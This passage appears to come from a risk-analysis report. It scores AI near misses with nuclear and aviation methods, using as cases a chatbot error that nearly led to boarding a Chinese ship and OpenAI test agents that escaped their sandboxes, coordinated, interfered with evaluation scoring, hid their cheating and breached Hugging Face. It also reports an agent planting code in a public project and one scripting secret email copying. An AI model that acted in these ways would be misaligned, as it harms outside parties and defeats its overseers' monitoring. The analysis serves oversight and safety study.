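### The Chinese cargo ship

On 18 September, CNN reported that US forces had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier in the year. The evidence is weaker than for the other cases. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* notes that neither the Pentagon nor the special operations command involved has issued a statement.

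The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* gives a fuller account of what CNN's sources said. During the war with Iran, an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. Its answer, which combined classified and public material, was wrong: it said the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The analyst didn't notice the mistake, used AI again to put the findings into the standard format, and sent the report up the chain of command, where commanders believed it. Boarding teams were getting ready and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely, realised that its conclusion came from a chatbot, and called off the operation.

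The initiating event is the chatbot's wrong answer, and the end state is that US forces board the ship.

| Layer | What happened | Probability to enter |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's own check | Failed | 1 |
| Any review before the report went out | Failed, if there was one | 1 |
| The commanders' judgement on receiving it | Failed | 1 |
| The officials' closer look | Held | Unknown |
| Any later reason to call off the boarding | Faced no demand | Unknown |

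The score depends mostly on why the officials looked again. If they check the basis of every such report before an operation, the check was a safety layer working as designed and may deserve a lot of credit. If someone happened to have doubts that day, it was an improvised recovery, like that of the engineer who was looking into a slow network, and deserves little. If nothing later would have stopped the boarding, the invented failure probabilities from that example give a score of 0.2 for a routine check and 0.9 for a lucky one.

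Public reports don't settle whether the check was routine. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is no information about which verification procedures the military applied before the report reached the people preparing the operation. The late timing is a reason to suspect it wasn't routine, because a routine check would normally come before the aircraft took off. But the military may also have a standard review just before an armed boarding.

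The standard format may have weakened the commanders' judgement as a safety layer. The report looked like any other, so they had no sign that a chatbot had supplied its main conclusion. They probably assumed the analyst had checked it, so the analyst's failure made theirs more likely. Multiplying separate error rates for the analyst and the commanders would therefore understate how often such a report reaches the last check.

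CNN's sources also said similar errors had happened before. Records of those errors could provide the missing probability. For example, if 20 false reports had reached the stage of planning an operation and officials had caught 15 of them in time, the failure probability would be 0.25. That estimate would probably apply only to units with similar procedures. According to Hindustan Times, different parts of the government use different AI tools under different standards, with no common standard for verifying the results.

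One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". War is a different end state, reached through more forks after the boarding. Suppose the chance of a boarding was 0.5, and the chance of a boarding leading to war was one in 1,000. The score for war would then be 0.0005, or one in 2,000. A regulator could still find that score more alarming than the 0.5, because a war would be so much worse.

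### The Hugging Face breach

The chatbot in the ship case made a mistake but didn't try to get past anyone's defences, unlike the agents that entered Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, made the Hugging Face breach the subject of its first thematic brief. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reports that the brief distinguishes a system that gives a wrong answer from one that consistently pursues a goal its users don't want. A more capable system can give fewer wrong answers, but it can also pursue an unwanted goal more effectively.

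This distinction affects the failure probabilities. A better chatbot would probably have made the ship incident less likely without changing how carefully the officials checked the report. More capable agents in OpenAI's test would have raised the chance of failure at every layer at once, so failure probabilities measured against older agents would be too low.

The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* summarises a review by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, of how AI agents behaved in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity tasks in separate, closed test environments, and some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. The agents found ways to communicate, divided up the work, and tried to interfere with how the evaluation scored them. They also reached the internet, and many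 of them then went to Hugging Face to look for information that could help.

This breach was an accident for some end states and a near miss for others.

| End state | Did it occur? | Type of event |
|---|---|---|
| Agents enter an outside company's systems | Yes | Accident |
| Agents read customers' data | Yes, in five datasets | Accident |
| Agents alter models or software that the public downloads | Hugging Face found no evidence of it | Near miss |

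The second row took time to establish. Early on, Scientific American reported that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that Hugging Face was still investigating whether the breach affected customer data. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, an analysis by the security company Recorded Future, later reported that it affected five customer datasets, which apparently related to cybersecurity tests. An analyst who scored the breach in July with "customer data exposed" as the end state would have had to reclassify it from a possible near miss to an accident.

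OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes another revision. OpenAI first understood the breach mainly as a security problem and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. This moves the start of the tree back from the intrusion to the agents' choice of strategy. The score from the moment the agents were inside Hugging Face stays the same, but OpenAI should now estimate the frequency of such events based partly on how it trains its models and how often it gives them tasks they can't complete.

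### Four layers at once

The Panel's brief found failures in four layers at once: network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. If each layer failed independently one time in ten, all four would fail together once in 10,000 demands. The joint failure suggests that the layers depend on each other, but doesn't prove it, because hundreds of agents were running and each attempt to get out was another demand.

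The sequence of events is better evidence of dependence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* states that the agents tried to hide their cheating, and hiding makes monitoring less effective. Responders can't act until monitoring alerts them. An analyst should therefore make two estimates of the chance that the response fails, one for cases where monitoring worked and one for cases where it didn't.

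Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and that OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July. A response by OpenAI that began with its own detection would have come at least six days after the intrusion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had detected and contained the agent, so the layer that held belonged to the victim.

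In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the Panel's brief treats the breach primarily as a failure of the model's alignment and neglects corporate oversight and liability. Their criticism is only partly fair. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws the immediate lesson that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, although it treats the way developers train agents as the more serious concern.

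An event tree can include both explanations. The agents' behaviour is the initiating event, and the company's oversight determines how many safety layers could stop it and how well they work. As with the broken generator at Sequoyah, the score is the same whoever is to blame. Tucker and colleagues are mainly concerned with who should be held responsible for the breach, which a score can't determine.

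### How close did the breach come to something worse?

For the end state in which the agents alter software that the public downloads, the score is a product of three probabilities:

P(software altered) = P(agents try) × P(internal barriers fail, given that they try) × P(containment comes too late, given both)

The agents were looking for help with their tests, and planting code in other people's software may not have helped. But their lack of interest wasn't a safety layer, and an analyst shouldn't treat it as certain. Less than two weeks later, the agent at AISI tried to plant code in a public project to solve its cybersecurity challenge. That agent ran on a different company's model and had a different task, so its behaviour doesn't give a probability for OpenAI's agents, but it does make a probability close to zero hard to defend.

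The number of agents also matters. If 500 agents each independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of trying, the chance that at least one would try would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. But these agents shared discoveries and divided up work, so they could all have followed one agent's idea or all ignored it.

Hugging Face is in the best position to estimate the second probability. It could give professional testers the same access that the agents had, in a copy of its systems, and see how often the testers reach the parts that publish software to the public. Estimating the third probability requires knowing how long the agents would have needed and how quickly Hugging Face would usually detect them. Its success in July is one data point.

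The breach is even harder to score against loss of control, the harm the Panel worries about most. The Panel defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and that the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. On his view, the breach also counts as an accident when scored against loss of control.

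The word "reliably" makes it hard to tell whether he is right. People did stop the agents, but one success doesn't show that they could do so reliably. An end state needs to be an event that clearly happened or didn't, such as "the agents keep running for an hour after the company orders them to stop". The Panel gives no probability or timing for severe loss of control, and warns that stopping these agents doesn't ensure that people will keep control of more capable ones.

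### Score, damage and attention

The near-miss scores for the four cases are too imprecise to publish, but the cases' trees still allow a rough comparison of how much protection was left before the next harm.

| Case | Known damage | Next harm | What still stood in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents accessed credentials, internal data and five customer datasets | Altered public models or software | Containment, internal barriers, and the agents' apparent lack of interest |
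| Chinese ship | A wasted operation | An armed boarding | One late check, and perhaps something after it |
| AISI | No real-world harm found | Malicious code in a public project | One maintainer |
| Philadelphia | A false form in the spam records | A detective receives a false tip | A spam filter and a human reviewer |

The ship and AISI cases probably score highest, because only one human check was left in each. Which of the two scores higher depends on the missing probabilities. Philadelphia probably scores lower than both, because two layers were left. For example, if the spam filter misses one false tip in five and reviewers forward nine in ten of those, Philadelphia scores 0.18. If nothing else would have stopped the boarding, the ship case scores lower than that only if the officials' check catches more than 82% of false reports. The Hugging Face breach can't be ranked until someone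 estimates how likely the agents were to attempt something worse.

The next harms also differ greatly in severity. If a regulator considers a mistaken armed boarding 1,000 times as bad as a false tip that reaches a detective, the ship case deserves more concern than the tip case even if its score is 100 times lower.

The ranking by actual damage is clearer at the top. The Hugging Face breach comes first because it is the only one of the four in which agents are known to have broken into an outside company's systems and read its data. It also got the strongest political response, which is a rough substitute for a count of press coverage. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists questions from Congress, an industry pledge, disclosures by two other AI companies and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to "ban superintelligence". 80,000 Hours considers loss of control over AI the world's most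 pressing problem, but acknowledges that the damage wasn't significant.

The Hugging Face accident drew the most attention and did the most damage, but the ship and AISI cases probably had the least protection left. The attention is justified, because an accident in which four layers fail deserves a thorough investigation. But a regulator who started with the most widely discussed event could easily spend less time on the ship case, where the most useful fact, why the officials took a second look, is still unknown.

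A later event could score high even though it reportedly did no damage. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts intended to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times reports that the agent never ran the scripts or sent an email, so an outcome grade would be zero. The score could be low if a filter or permission limit would have blocked the scripts. If nothing but the agent's failure to run them prevented the copying, the score is the chance that it would have run them. Nobody has measured how often agents that get this far go on to run their scripts.

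## What do many near misses say about the chance of an accident?

Suppose a monitor misses an unauthorised command and a reviewer stops it. One manager may be alarmed that a layer failed, while another may be reassured that the reviewer caught the command. They disagree about whether the next attempt is more likely to succeed than the company had thought. The near-miss score doesn't settle this, because it measures how close this event came to harm.

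### Updating on one near miss

Bayesian updating combines an earlier estimate with new evidence. For a layer that either works or fails, analysts often express the earlier estimate as a beta distribution, Beta(a, b). It has the same effect as a record of a failures and b successes:

Mean failure probability = a ÷ (a + b)

Each new failure adds 1 to a, and each new success adds 1 to b. Suppose the company has little experience with either layer. It starts with Beta(1, 9) for the monitor and Beta(2, 8) for the reviewer.

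| | Before the near miss | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor fails | 1/10 = 0.10 | 2/11 ≈ 0.18 |
| Reviewer fails | 2/10 = 0.20 | 2/11 ≈ 0.18 |
| Both fail, if independent | 0.020 | 0.033 |

The estimated chance that a command gets past both layers rises by about 65%, so the alarmed manager is right. The reviewer's success was not surprising, but the monitor's failure was, because the company expected the monitor to work nine times out of ten.

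A near miss can also lower the estimated chance of an accident if the company knows the monitor well and the reviewer poorly. If the monitor has already missed 100 commands out of 1,000, one more miss raises its estimated failure rate only from 0.100 to 0.101. The reviewer's estimated failure rate still falls from 0.20 to 0.18, so the product of the two rates falls from 0.020 to 0.018. As a rough rule for a monitor that rarely fails, concern should rise after a near miss if the monitor's record contains fewer failures than the reviewer's record contains trials.

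A near miss is also evidence about how often attempts occur. Suppose the company's earlier estimate was equivalent to having seen one attempt in ten years, and an attempt then occurs in the first year of operation. The estimated rate rises from 0.1 to 2/11, or about 0.18, attempts a year. With the figures in the table, expected harm triples from 0.002 to 0.006 a year. Even with the well-tested monitor, it rises to about 0.0033.

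These updates assume that the company doesn't change its layers. If it fixes the flaw that made the monitor fail, that failure is weaker evidence about the repaired monitor.

### Why people feel safer after a near miss

Many people worry less about near misses than the arithmetic justifies. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that organisations fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and feel safer afterwards. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups failure data but gave only one a paragraph about near misses. That group made riskier choices.

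Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied how people respond to near misses involving hazards such as hurricanes and a storm that threatens an oil rig. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and took more risks. But a near miss can also prompt people to act, depending on how they interpret it. People may therefore respond differently to an incident report that reads "review prevented the transfer" than to one that reads "one approval would have released the customer database".

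Their definition of a near miss is narrower than the one used here, since it covers good outcomes that depended on chance and excludes last-minute rescues. The experiments therefore apply most directly to cases like the stolen database that didn't fit in the outside account. The reviewer failed there too, so the reviewer's estimated chance of failure rises to 3/11, and the chance that both layers fail rises from 0.020 to 0.050. That event gives no reason to feel safer, though a catch by the reviewer would justify some reassurance about the reviewer.

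If attempts are independent, ten near misses don't make the eleventh attempt more dangerous, but they may show that every attempt was more dangerous than the company had thought. AIHA's article *interpreting near misses* says safety professionals are prone to the gambler's fallacy of thinking that a run of near misses makes an accident "overdue".

### Adding up the scores

Analysts can use a collection of near misses to estimate how often accidents will happen, even if none has happened yet. The simplest estimate is:

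Accidents per year ≈ sum of the near-miss scores ÷ years of operation

*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) uses this method to check the accident frequencies that reactor risk models predict. It takes the frequency of events from the record and uses the risk model to estimate the chance that each event would have ended in core damage. The NRC lists tracking core damage risk over time as one aim of its precursor programme.

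Suppose the invented company runs one agent for two years, which is two system-years of operation. It records one attempt that only the reviewer stopped, two that the monitor stopped and one that the filter blocked. With the original scores, the estimate is:

(0.2 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.001) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.12 harms a year

The estimate is about one successful unauthorised action every eight years. The first event contributes 83% of the total, and without it the estimate would be 0.02 a year. A single event is weak evidence of how often such events happen. At 95% confidence, the expected number in two years could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6, so this event's contribution could be from 0.003 to 0.56 harms a year.

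### Counting the same risk more than once

The sum also has a systematic error, which the NRC acknowledged in its report on the precursors of 1980 and 1981. Suppose N initiating events call on one safety layer, and it fails i times. Each failure adds 1 to the sum. Under the failure memory rule, each of the N − i successes adds the layer's average failure probability, i/N. If failures are rare, the total is:

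i + (N − i) × i/N ≈ 2i

The layer failed i times, but the sum counts almost twice as many failures. With several layers the error grows. These are the scores for 1,000 attempts against the company's three layers, with an accident scored as 1:

| What happened | Attempts | Score of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter stopped it | 950 | 0.001 | 0.95 |
| The monitor stopped it | 45 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
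| The reviewer stopped it | 4 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| The action succeeded | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| All | 1,000 | | 3.65 |

Only one action succeeded, but the scores add up to 3.65. The 0.001 score for a blocked attempt already includes the chance that an attempt gets past the filter and the monitor, so when another attempt does get past them, adding its higher score counts that risk again.

The company can avoid this by scoring every attempt from the same point in the event tree. It can count all 1,000 attempts at 0.001, the 50 that got past the filter at 0.02, or the five that got past both the filter and the monitor at 0.2. Each method gives a total of 1.

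The same three methods give very different results for the two-year record:

| Events counted | Calculation | Harms a year |
|---|---|---|
| All four attempts | 4 × 0.001 ÷ 2 | 0.002 |
| Three that got past the filter | 3 × 0.02 ÷ 2 | 0.03 |
| One that got past the filter and the monitor | 1 × 0.2 ÷ 2 | 0.1 |

Some disagreement is normal with so few events, but a factor of 50 suggests something is wrong. A filter that misses 5% of attempts would miss three or more out of four only about once in 2,000 sets of four attempts. Either the filter is much worse than its tests suggested, or the record omits most of the attempts it blocked. At the earlier rate of 0.05 attempts a day, the company should have seen about 36 attempts in two years, so missing records are a likely explanation.

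Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, show that adding the scores overestimates how often core damage occurs. They propose a Bayesian method that uses both failures and successes. For the company, such a method would estimate each layer's failure probability from all the demands on it, then run the estimates through the event tree once. If the first layer misses 50 of 1,000 attempts, the second misses five of those 50 and the third misses one of those five, the method gives the correct rate of about one successful action per 1,000 attempts. They also propose calculating the probability that at least one accident would have occurred over a past period, given the whole record.

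The size of the overcount depends on where the failure probabilities come from. Suppose a filter misses ten out of 100 real attempts. If the company uses this 10% rate for the 90 attempts the filter caught, the sum is 19 failures. If it uses a 1% rate from laboratory tests, the sum is 10.9, which is close to the true count of ten only because the laboratory rate is too low.

The NRC's early estimates also contained an error in the opposite direction. When an event involved two safety functions and neither had failed, analysts multiplied their separate failure probabilities, even if the same badly trained team maintained both. Overall, the estimates could therefore be too high or too low.

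### Paths that never enter the sum

A sum of scores can include only the accident paths in the risk model. In the NRC's analysis of 1980 and 1981, about 47% of the estimated core damage frequency for pressurised water reactors, one of the two American designs, came from sequences that didn't fit the standard event trees easily, so analysts had to model them separately. According to Wheatley and colleagues, the NRC's models still failed to capture 30% of the notable American precursors between 2000 and 2010.

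Analysts found those gaps because events occurred that the models couldn't represent. Other dangers are never scored. In 1980, coolant corroded several studs on the reactor coolant pumps at the Fort Calhoun nuclear plant in Nebraska. Further damage could have caused a large leak, but the reviewers couldn't estimate its probability and left the event out, so it added nothing to the national estimate.

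Scores can also miss how close an outside hazard came to causing damage. Siu, Gifford and colleagues (2018), in *Qualitative PRA Insights from Operational Events*, explain that the NRC's precursor scores include the chance that more equipment fails at random, but not the chance that a storm or flood would have been worse. If floodwater stops just below the emergency pumps, the score can be very low because no pump failed.

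AI companies could make the same mistake. Suppose an attacker tries ten disguised commands and gives up after the filter blocks them all. A score based on the filter's ordinary miss rate leaves out the chance that the attacker could have been more skilled. The company would have to include attackers of different ability in its model, just as a flood model has to include water levels higher than those seen so far.

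The record also depends on what people report. At a National Academies workshop, Tjerk van der Schaaf described blind spots in reporting systems that cause many types of near miss to go unreported. In its early work, the NRC checked whether its reviewers had missed precursors in the reports. The reviewers had read more than 8,400 report summaries from 1980 and 1981, examined about 390 reports in detail and selected 58 precursors. They then reviewed a random tenth of the 1981 reports again and found no missed precursors. From this they estimated that they had identified at least 81% of the precursors in the reports, though the check couldn't find events that nobody had reported.

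### Two events out of 74

The number of near misses can be a poor guide to their total risk. Hunter reports that in the NRC's record for 2015 to 2024, two of the 74 precursors, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the summed risk. On average, each of these two contributed about 67 times as much risk as each of the others.

Without those two events, the number of precursors would have fallen by less than 3%, but the total risk would have fallen by almost two-thirds. Preventing half of the other 72 would have nearly halved the number of precursors but reduced the total risk by only about a sixth. A regulator that set a target for the number of precursors would give a plant equal credit for preventing an event of either kind.

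The NRC tracks an index of summed risk as well as the count of precursors. The index spreads the risk of a long-lasting degraded condition over its duration, which the score of a single event doesn't do. Neither the index nor the overall count shows a statistically significant trend over the decade. The total of 74 precursors is the lowest for any ten-year period since the programme began, but the 16 diesel generator precursors in the last three years equal the highest three-year number on record.

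Hunter found no rising trends and concludes that licensees' risk management and the NRC's oversight remain effective. The data support this only weakly, because two events dominate the index and risk could change substantially without producing a significant trend in ten years. The one significant trend among the nine groups tested, a decrease at boiling water reactors, may be due to chance. If the nine tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 37% even if nothing had changed.

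Changes in method make longer comparisons uncertain. Precursor data gave an estimated core damage frequency of 2.3×10⁻³ per reactor-year for 1969 to 1979 and 1.6×10⁻⁴ for 1980 and 1981. The NRC calculated both on the same basis, but advised readers to treat the difference only as a sign of a downward trend. Wheatley and colleagues compare several decades and find that the frequency fell by a factor of about 100 after the Three Mile Island accident. Sattison warns against inferring overall trends from the programme's reports, because the NRC repeatedly changed its selection criteria and risk models. Some of the improvement is probably real, since plants made major safety changes after the accident, but the factor of 100 is uncertain.

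### What precursors showed before major accidents

Comparing the estimates with actual accidents is a better test. Wheatley and colleagues count five reactors with core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi. They also estimate core damage frequencies for four groups of countries from precursors, and list the contribution of these accidents separately. Multiplying the remaining frequency by the reactor-years gives the number of damaged cores that the other precursors imply:

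| Region | Reactor-years | Damaged cores implied by other precursors | Damaged cores that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,300 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Northern and Western Europe, and Canada | 5,500 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Japan, South Korea and India | 2,800 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union | 2,300 | 1.1 | 1 |
| All | 14,900 | 3.2 | 5 |

The overall match is surprisingly good. If every reactor had just met the guideline limit for older plants, one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, the expected number would have been only 1.5. But five damaged cores in three accidents are too few to distinguish a correct estimate from one that is wrong by a factor of two. The estimates outside the United States are also very imprecise. Wheatley and colleagues converted them from ratings on the International Nuclear Event Scale, which didn't exist until 1990, four years after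 Chernobyl, so nobody could have produced this table before that accident.

The regional results are less reassuring. Risk estimated from precursors is correctly highest in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, although the data include events after Chernobyl. Without the extreme external events in Japan, the group that includes Japan has a risk much like that of the United States and Western Europe, so the sum gave no particular reason to expect a tsunami to damage three reactors at one site.

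In December 1999, a storm cut power at the Blayais plant in France, and waves came over the dyke and flooded parts of two reactor units, disabling several emergency pumps. Siu and colleagues scored the event above one in 1,000, high enough for a significant precursor on the NRC's scale. Experts now regard it as a precursor to Fukushima, but it apparently had little influence on most risk analysts until after 2011. Its score would have been high enough to justify action, but an international sum would have combined it with hundreds of other events and hidden what was special about it.

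Three Mile Island wasn't a real test of the method, because the precursor programme started only after that accident. The programme's estimate for 1969 to 1979 showed in hindsight that the risk had been high. Wheatley and colleagues note that all the major accidents had forerunners, but forerunners are much easier to recognise after the accident. To judge how useful a forerunner is as a warning, analysts would also need to know how many similar events were never followed by an accident.

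### What AI records lack

Analysts can't yet calculate a credible accident frequency from public records of AI near misses, mainly because they don't have the denominators.

The early precursor analysts divided the failures of each safety function by an estimate of how often tests and real events had called on it. Chemical plants can collect such data automatically. *Don't Miss Important Warning Signs*, an editorial from AIChE, a chemical engineers' association, reports that researchers have used plants' alarm databases to trace each abnormal event through the safety systems and estimate, with Bayesian methods, how likely those systems are to fail. An AI company could do the same with logs that record every command that reaches each layer and what the layer does with it.

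Public reports mostly cover failures, which makes a Bayesian estimate far too high. Suppose three reports describe misses by the monitor that started with Beta(1, 9):

| Evidence entered | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|
| Three misses and no successes | 4/13 ≈ 0.31 |
| Three misses and 97 successes | 4/110 ≈ 0.04 |

The reports are identical in both cases. Only the company knows about the 97 successes, and even its own logs leave out misses that nobody noticed.

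Common definitions matter as much as complete logs. Companies may differ in what they count as one attempt and how they measure operating time. If the two-year agent ran as 50 simultaneous copies, the company could divide its total score by two system-years, which gives 0.12 harms a year for the whole system, or by 100 copy-years, which gives 0.0024 for each copy. Both can be correct, but a reader who compares one company's rate per system-year with another's rate per copy-year will be wrong by a factor of 50.

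When the share of near misses that people report changes, the recorded trend can be the opposite of the real one. Suppose 200 near misses occur in one year and people report 10% of them, then 100 occur the next year and people report 40%. The public record rises from 20 to 40 although the number of near misses has halved. A widely publicised accident could easily raise the reporting rate this way by making companies and journalists look harder.

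Comparable versions of an AI system are also scarce. Wheatley and colleagues justify combining data from many reactors on the grounds that most belong to the same generation, come from a limited number of vendors and face similar dangers. An AI company may replace its agent or monitor several times a year, so versions it no longer uses may account for much of its operating time. If the company in the two-year example replaced the agent after 18 months and all four attempts came from the new version, dividing the same scores by that version's half-year of operation would give 0.48 harms a year, four times the original estimate.

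## How can a near miss be graded without reliable probabilities?

A company that replaces its agent several times a year may never collect enough data for a trustworthy failure probability. But it usually knows which layers failed, which one stopped the event, and which remained behind that layer. Nuclear and aviation authorities have schemes that grade events using this kind of information.

### Counting the layers that were left

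The International Nuclear Event Scale runs from 0 to 7. Its main purpose is to help experts, the media and the public understand how serious an event was, according to the NRC's *INES Rating Information and User's Manual*, which comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). *The International Nuclear Event Scale (INES)* (2001), also from the IAEA and NEA, classifies level 1 as an anomaly, level 2 as an incident, level 3 as a serious incident and levels 4 to 7 as accidents.

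National authorities rate an event by its effects on people and the environment, by damage to barriers inside the facility, and by the loss of "defence in depth", the overlapping safety provisions that compensate for each other's failures. The highest of the three ratings becomes the event's level. Energy Encyclopedia's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* notes that the defence-in-depth rating applies even to events with no radiological consequences, so a near miss can rate above zero.

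IAEA (2001) divides the defence-in-depth rating into three steps:

1. Work out the maximum potential consequences, meaning the level the event would have reached if every safety provision had failed.
2. Set a basic rating according to how effective the remaining provisions were.
3. Consider additional factors, such as a common-cause failure, poor procedures or a weak safety culture, which can raise the rating by one level.

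A correction to the manual added a final check of the result.

The second step depends on the type of facility. For a reactor in operation, the analyst combines the expected frequency of the initiating event with the state of the safety functions. For many other events, the analyst counts the independent layers that were left:

| Layers left | Worst outcome at level 5 to 7 | Worst outcome at level 3 or 4 | Worst outcome at level 1 or 2 |
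|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If we place the harm from the invented company's agent in the most severe column, the attempt the filter blocked rates 1, the one the monitor stopped rates 2, and the one only the reviewer stopped rates 3. The probabilistic scores of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.2 put them in the same order.

The table states no probabilities but implies some. The European Nuclear Society describes the scale as logarithmic, with each level about ten times as severe as the one below. In the most severe column, losing one of three layers raises the rating by one level, as if each layer failed about one time in ten. That matches the monitor's miss rate, but a reviewer who forwards nine out of ten believable false tips, as in the Philadelphia example, fails far more often. A simple count still gives that reviewer full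 credit as a layer.

The grades are also coarse. France rated the 1999 Blayais flood at level 2, an ordinary incident, although the flood's probabilistic score was high enough for the NRC's most serious category. No event can rate above 3 for loss of defence in depth alone, so the scale can't distinguish among the worst near misses.

For some decisions, a coarse grade is enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. If a near miss left one layer between an agent and a fatal accident, one more failure would have killed someone. A company with that goal can see that it has a problem without estimating how likely the last layer was to fail.

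### Weighing the barriers, as in aviation

The European Risk Classification Scheme, which an EU regulation of 2020 (Delegated Regulation 2020/2034) lays down, gives different barriers different weights. Aviation authorities use it to grade reported events as follows:

1. Identify the worst accident that the event was likely to lead to, and give it a letter for severity, which depends largely on how many people could have died.
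2. Go through a fixed list of eight barriers, which range from the design of the aircraft to a late recovery by the crew. Mark each one as having stopped the event, remained, failed or not applied.
3. Add up the weights of the barriers that remained or stopped the event, and convert the sum into a digit. A lower digit means that the event came closer to an accident.
4. Look up the letter and the digit in a matrix to get the risk grade.

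When analysts mark a barrier as remaining or failed, they also record whether they know this or assume it. AI companies could usefully do the same. For example, when the monitor stops a command, the reviewer behind it is not called on, and the company may only be assuming that someone was on duty.

Suppose the company's engineers apply the aviation logic to its two near misses, giving the filter a weight of 3, the monitor 2 and the reviewer 1. The worst likely outcome in both cases is a copied customer database.

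| What happened | Layers left | Weight left (out of 6) | Probabilistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter missed it and the monitor stopped it | 2 | 3 | 0.02 |
| The filter and the monitor missed it and the reviewer stopped it | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

All three methods rank the second event as more serious because it used up every layer that the first did and one more. The order stays the same whatever positive weights the engineers choose.

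The weights matter when different layers fail. If one event gets past only the filter and another gets past only the monitor, the remaining weight is 3 in the first case and 4 in the second. An engineer who thinks the monitor is the better layer would swap the weights, which would reverse the ranking of the two events.

There is a simple connection between weights and probabilities. If each layer's weight is the negative logarithm of its failure probability, adding weights is the same as multiplying probabilities:

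−log₁₀(0.1) − log₁₀(0.2) = 1 + 0.7 = 1.7, and 10^(−1.7) ≈ 0.02

Adding fixed weights therefore assumes independence, just as multiplying separate miss rates does. If the monitor misses half of what the filter misses, its weight should fall from 1 to 0.3 whenever the filter has missed the command, which a fixed weight can't do. With that adjustment, the remaining weight is 1.0 and the score is 0.1.

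The severity letter can also change the ranking. If the command that got past both layers would have copied only a public price list, and the other command would have copied a million customers' medical records, the aviation matrix could rank the near miss involving the medical records first. The probabilistic scores would do so only after the company had chosen an end state or weighted each score by severity.

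### Scores with a low and a high value

A company that has some test results but doesn't trust them can keep the probabilistic method and report a range. For the attempt that the monitor stopped, it needs two numbers:

- The chance that the monitor misses a command that the filter has missed. This is 0.1 if the two layers fail independently, and the company thinks it could be as high as 0.6 if they have the same blind spots.
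- The chance that the reviewer then approves the command. This is 0.2 according to tests without the monitor's ratings, and perhaps 0.6 if reviewers trust a rating of "low risk".

Low value = 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

High value = 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

The high value is 18 times the low one. The monitor's range accounts for a factor of six and the reviewer's for a factor of three, so the company should name the overlap between filter and monitor as the main source of the gap and test it first. If the monitor misses 50 of 100 commands that got past the filter, as in the earlier test, its range narrows to roughly 0.4 to 0.6. The score then lies between 0.08 and 0.36, and most of the remaining gap comes from the reviewer's range.

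The company should also explain how it chose the ends of each range. Multiplying two pessimistic values gives a result more pessimistic than either, so a high value calculated from 95% limits isn't necessarily a 95% limit itself.

Whether the gap matters depends on the decision. Suppose the company expects one more event of this kind before it can replace its monitor, and it could spend $500,000 now on a temporary fix that would certainly prevent harm.

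| Cost of the harm | Expected loss at 0.02 | Expected loss at 0.36 | Is the fix worth $500,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $20,000 | $360,000 | No, at either value |
| $10 million | $200,000 | $3.6 million | Only towards the high value |
| $100 million | $2 million | $36 million | Yes, at either value |

Only the middle row requires a choice between the two values. Buying the fix needlessly would waste $300,000 on average, while skipping it could cost $3.1 million more than buying it. The company should therefore act on the high value, especially if the harm is something money can't repair, such as a death.

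Acting on the high value also gives the company a reason to test its layers, because good results would lower that value. If it could act on the low value, it would have an incentive to test as little as possible.

The weakness of this policy is that it gives untested layers a value close to 1. A company with no tests would have to treat every near miss as an emergency and would have no way to decide which to deal with first.

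### When ranges can't rank events

The second event, which only the reviewer stopped, scores between 0.2 and 0.6. This overlaps with the first event's range of 0.02 to 0.36, but the two can still be ranked because both scores depend on the same unknown number, the reviewer's miss rate r. The second event scores r, and the first scores r multiplied by at most 0.6. The second is therefore at least about 1.7 times as serious, whatever the value of r.

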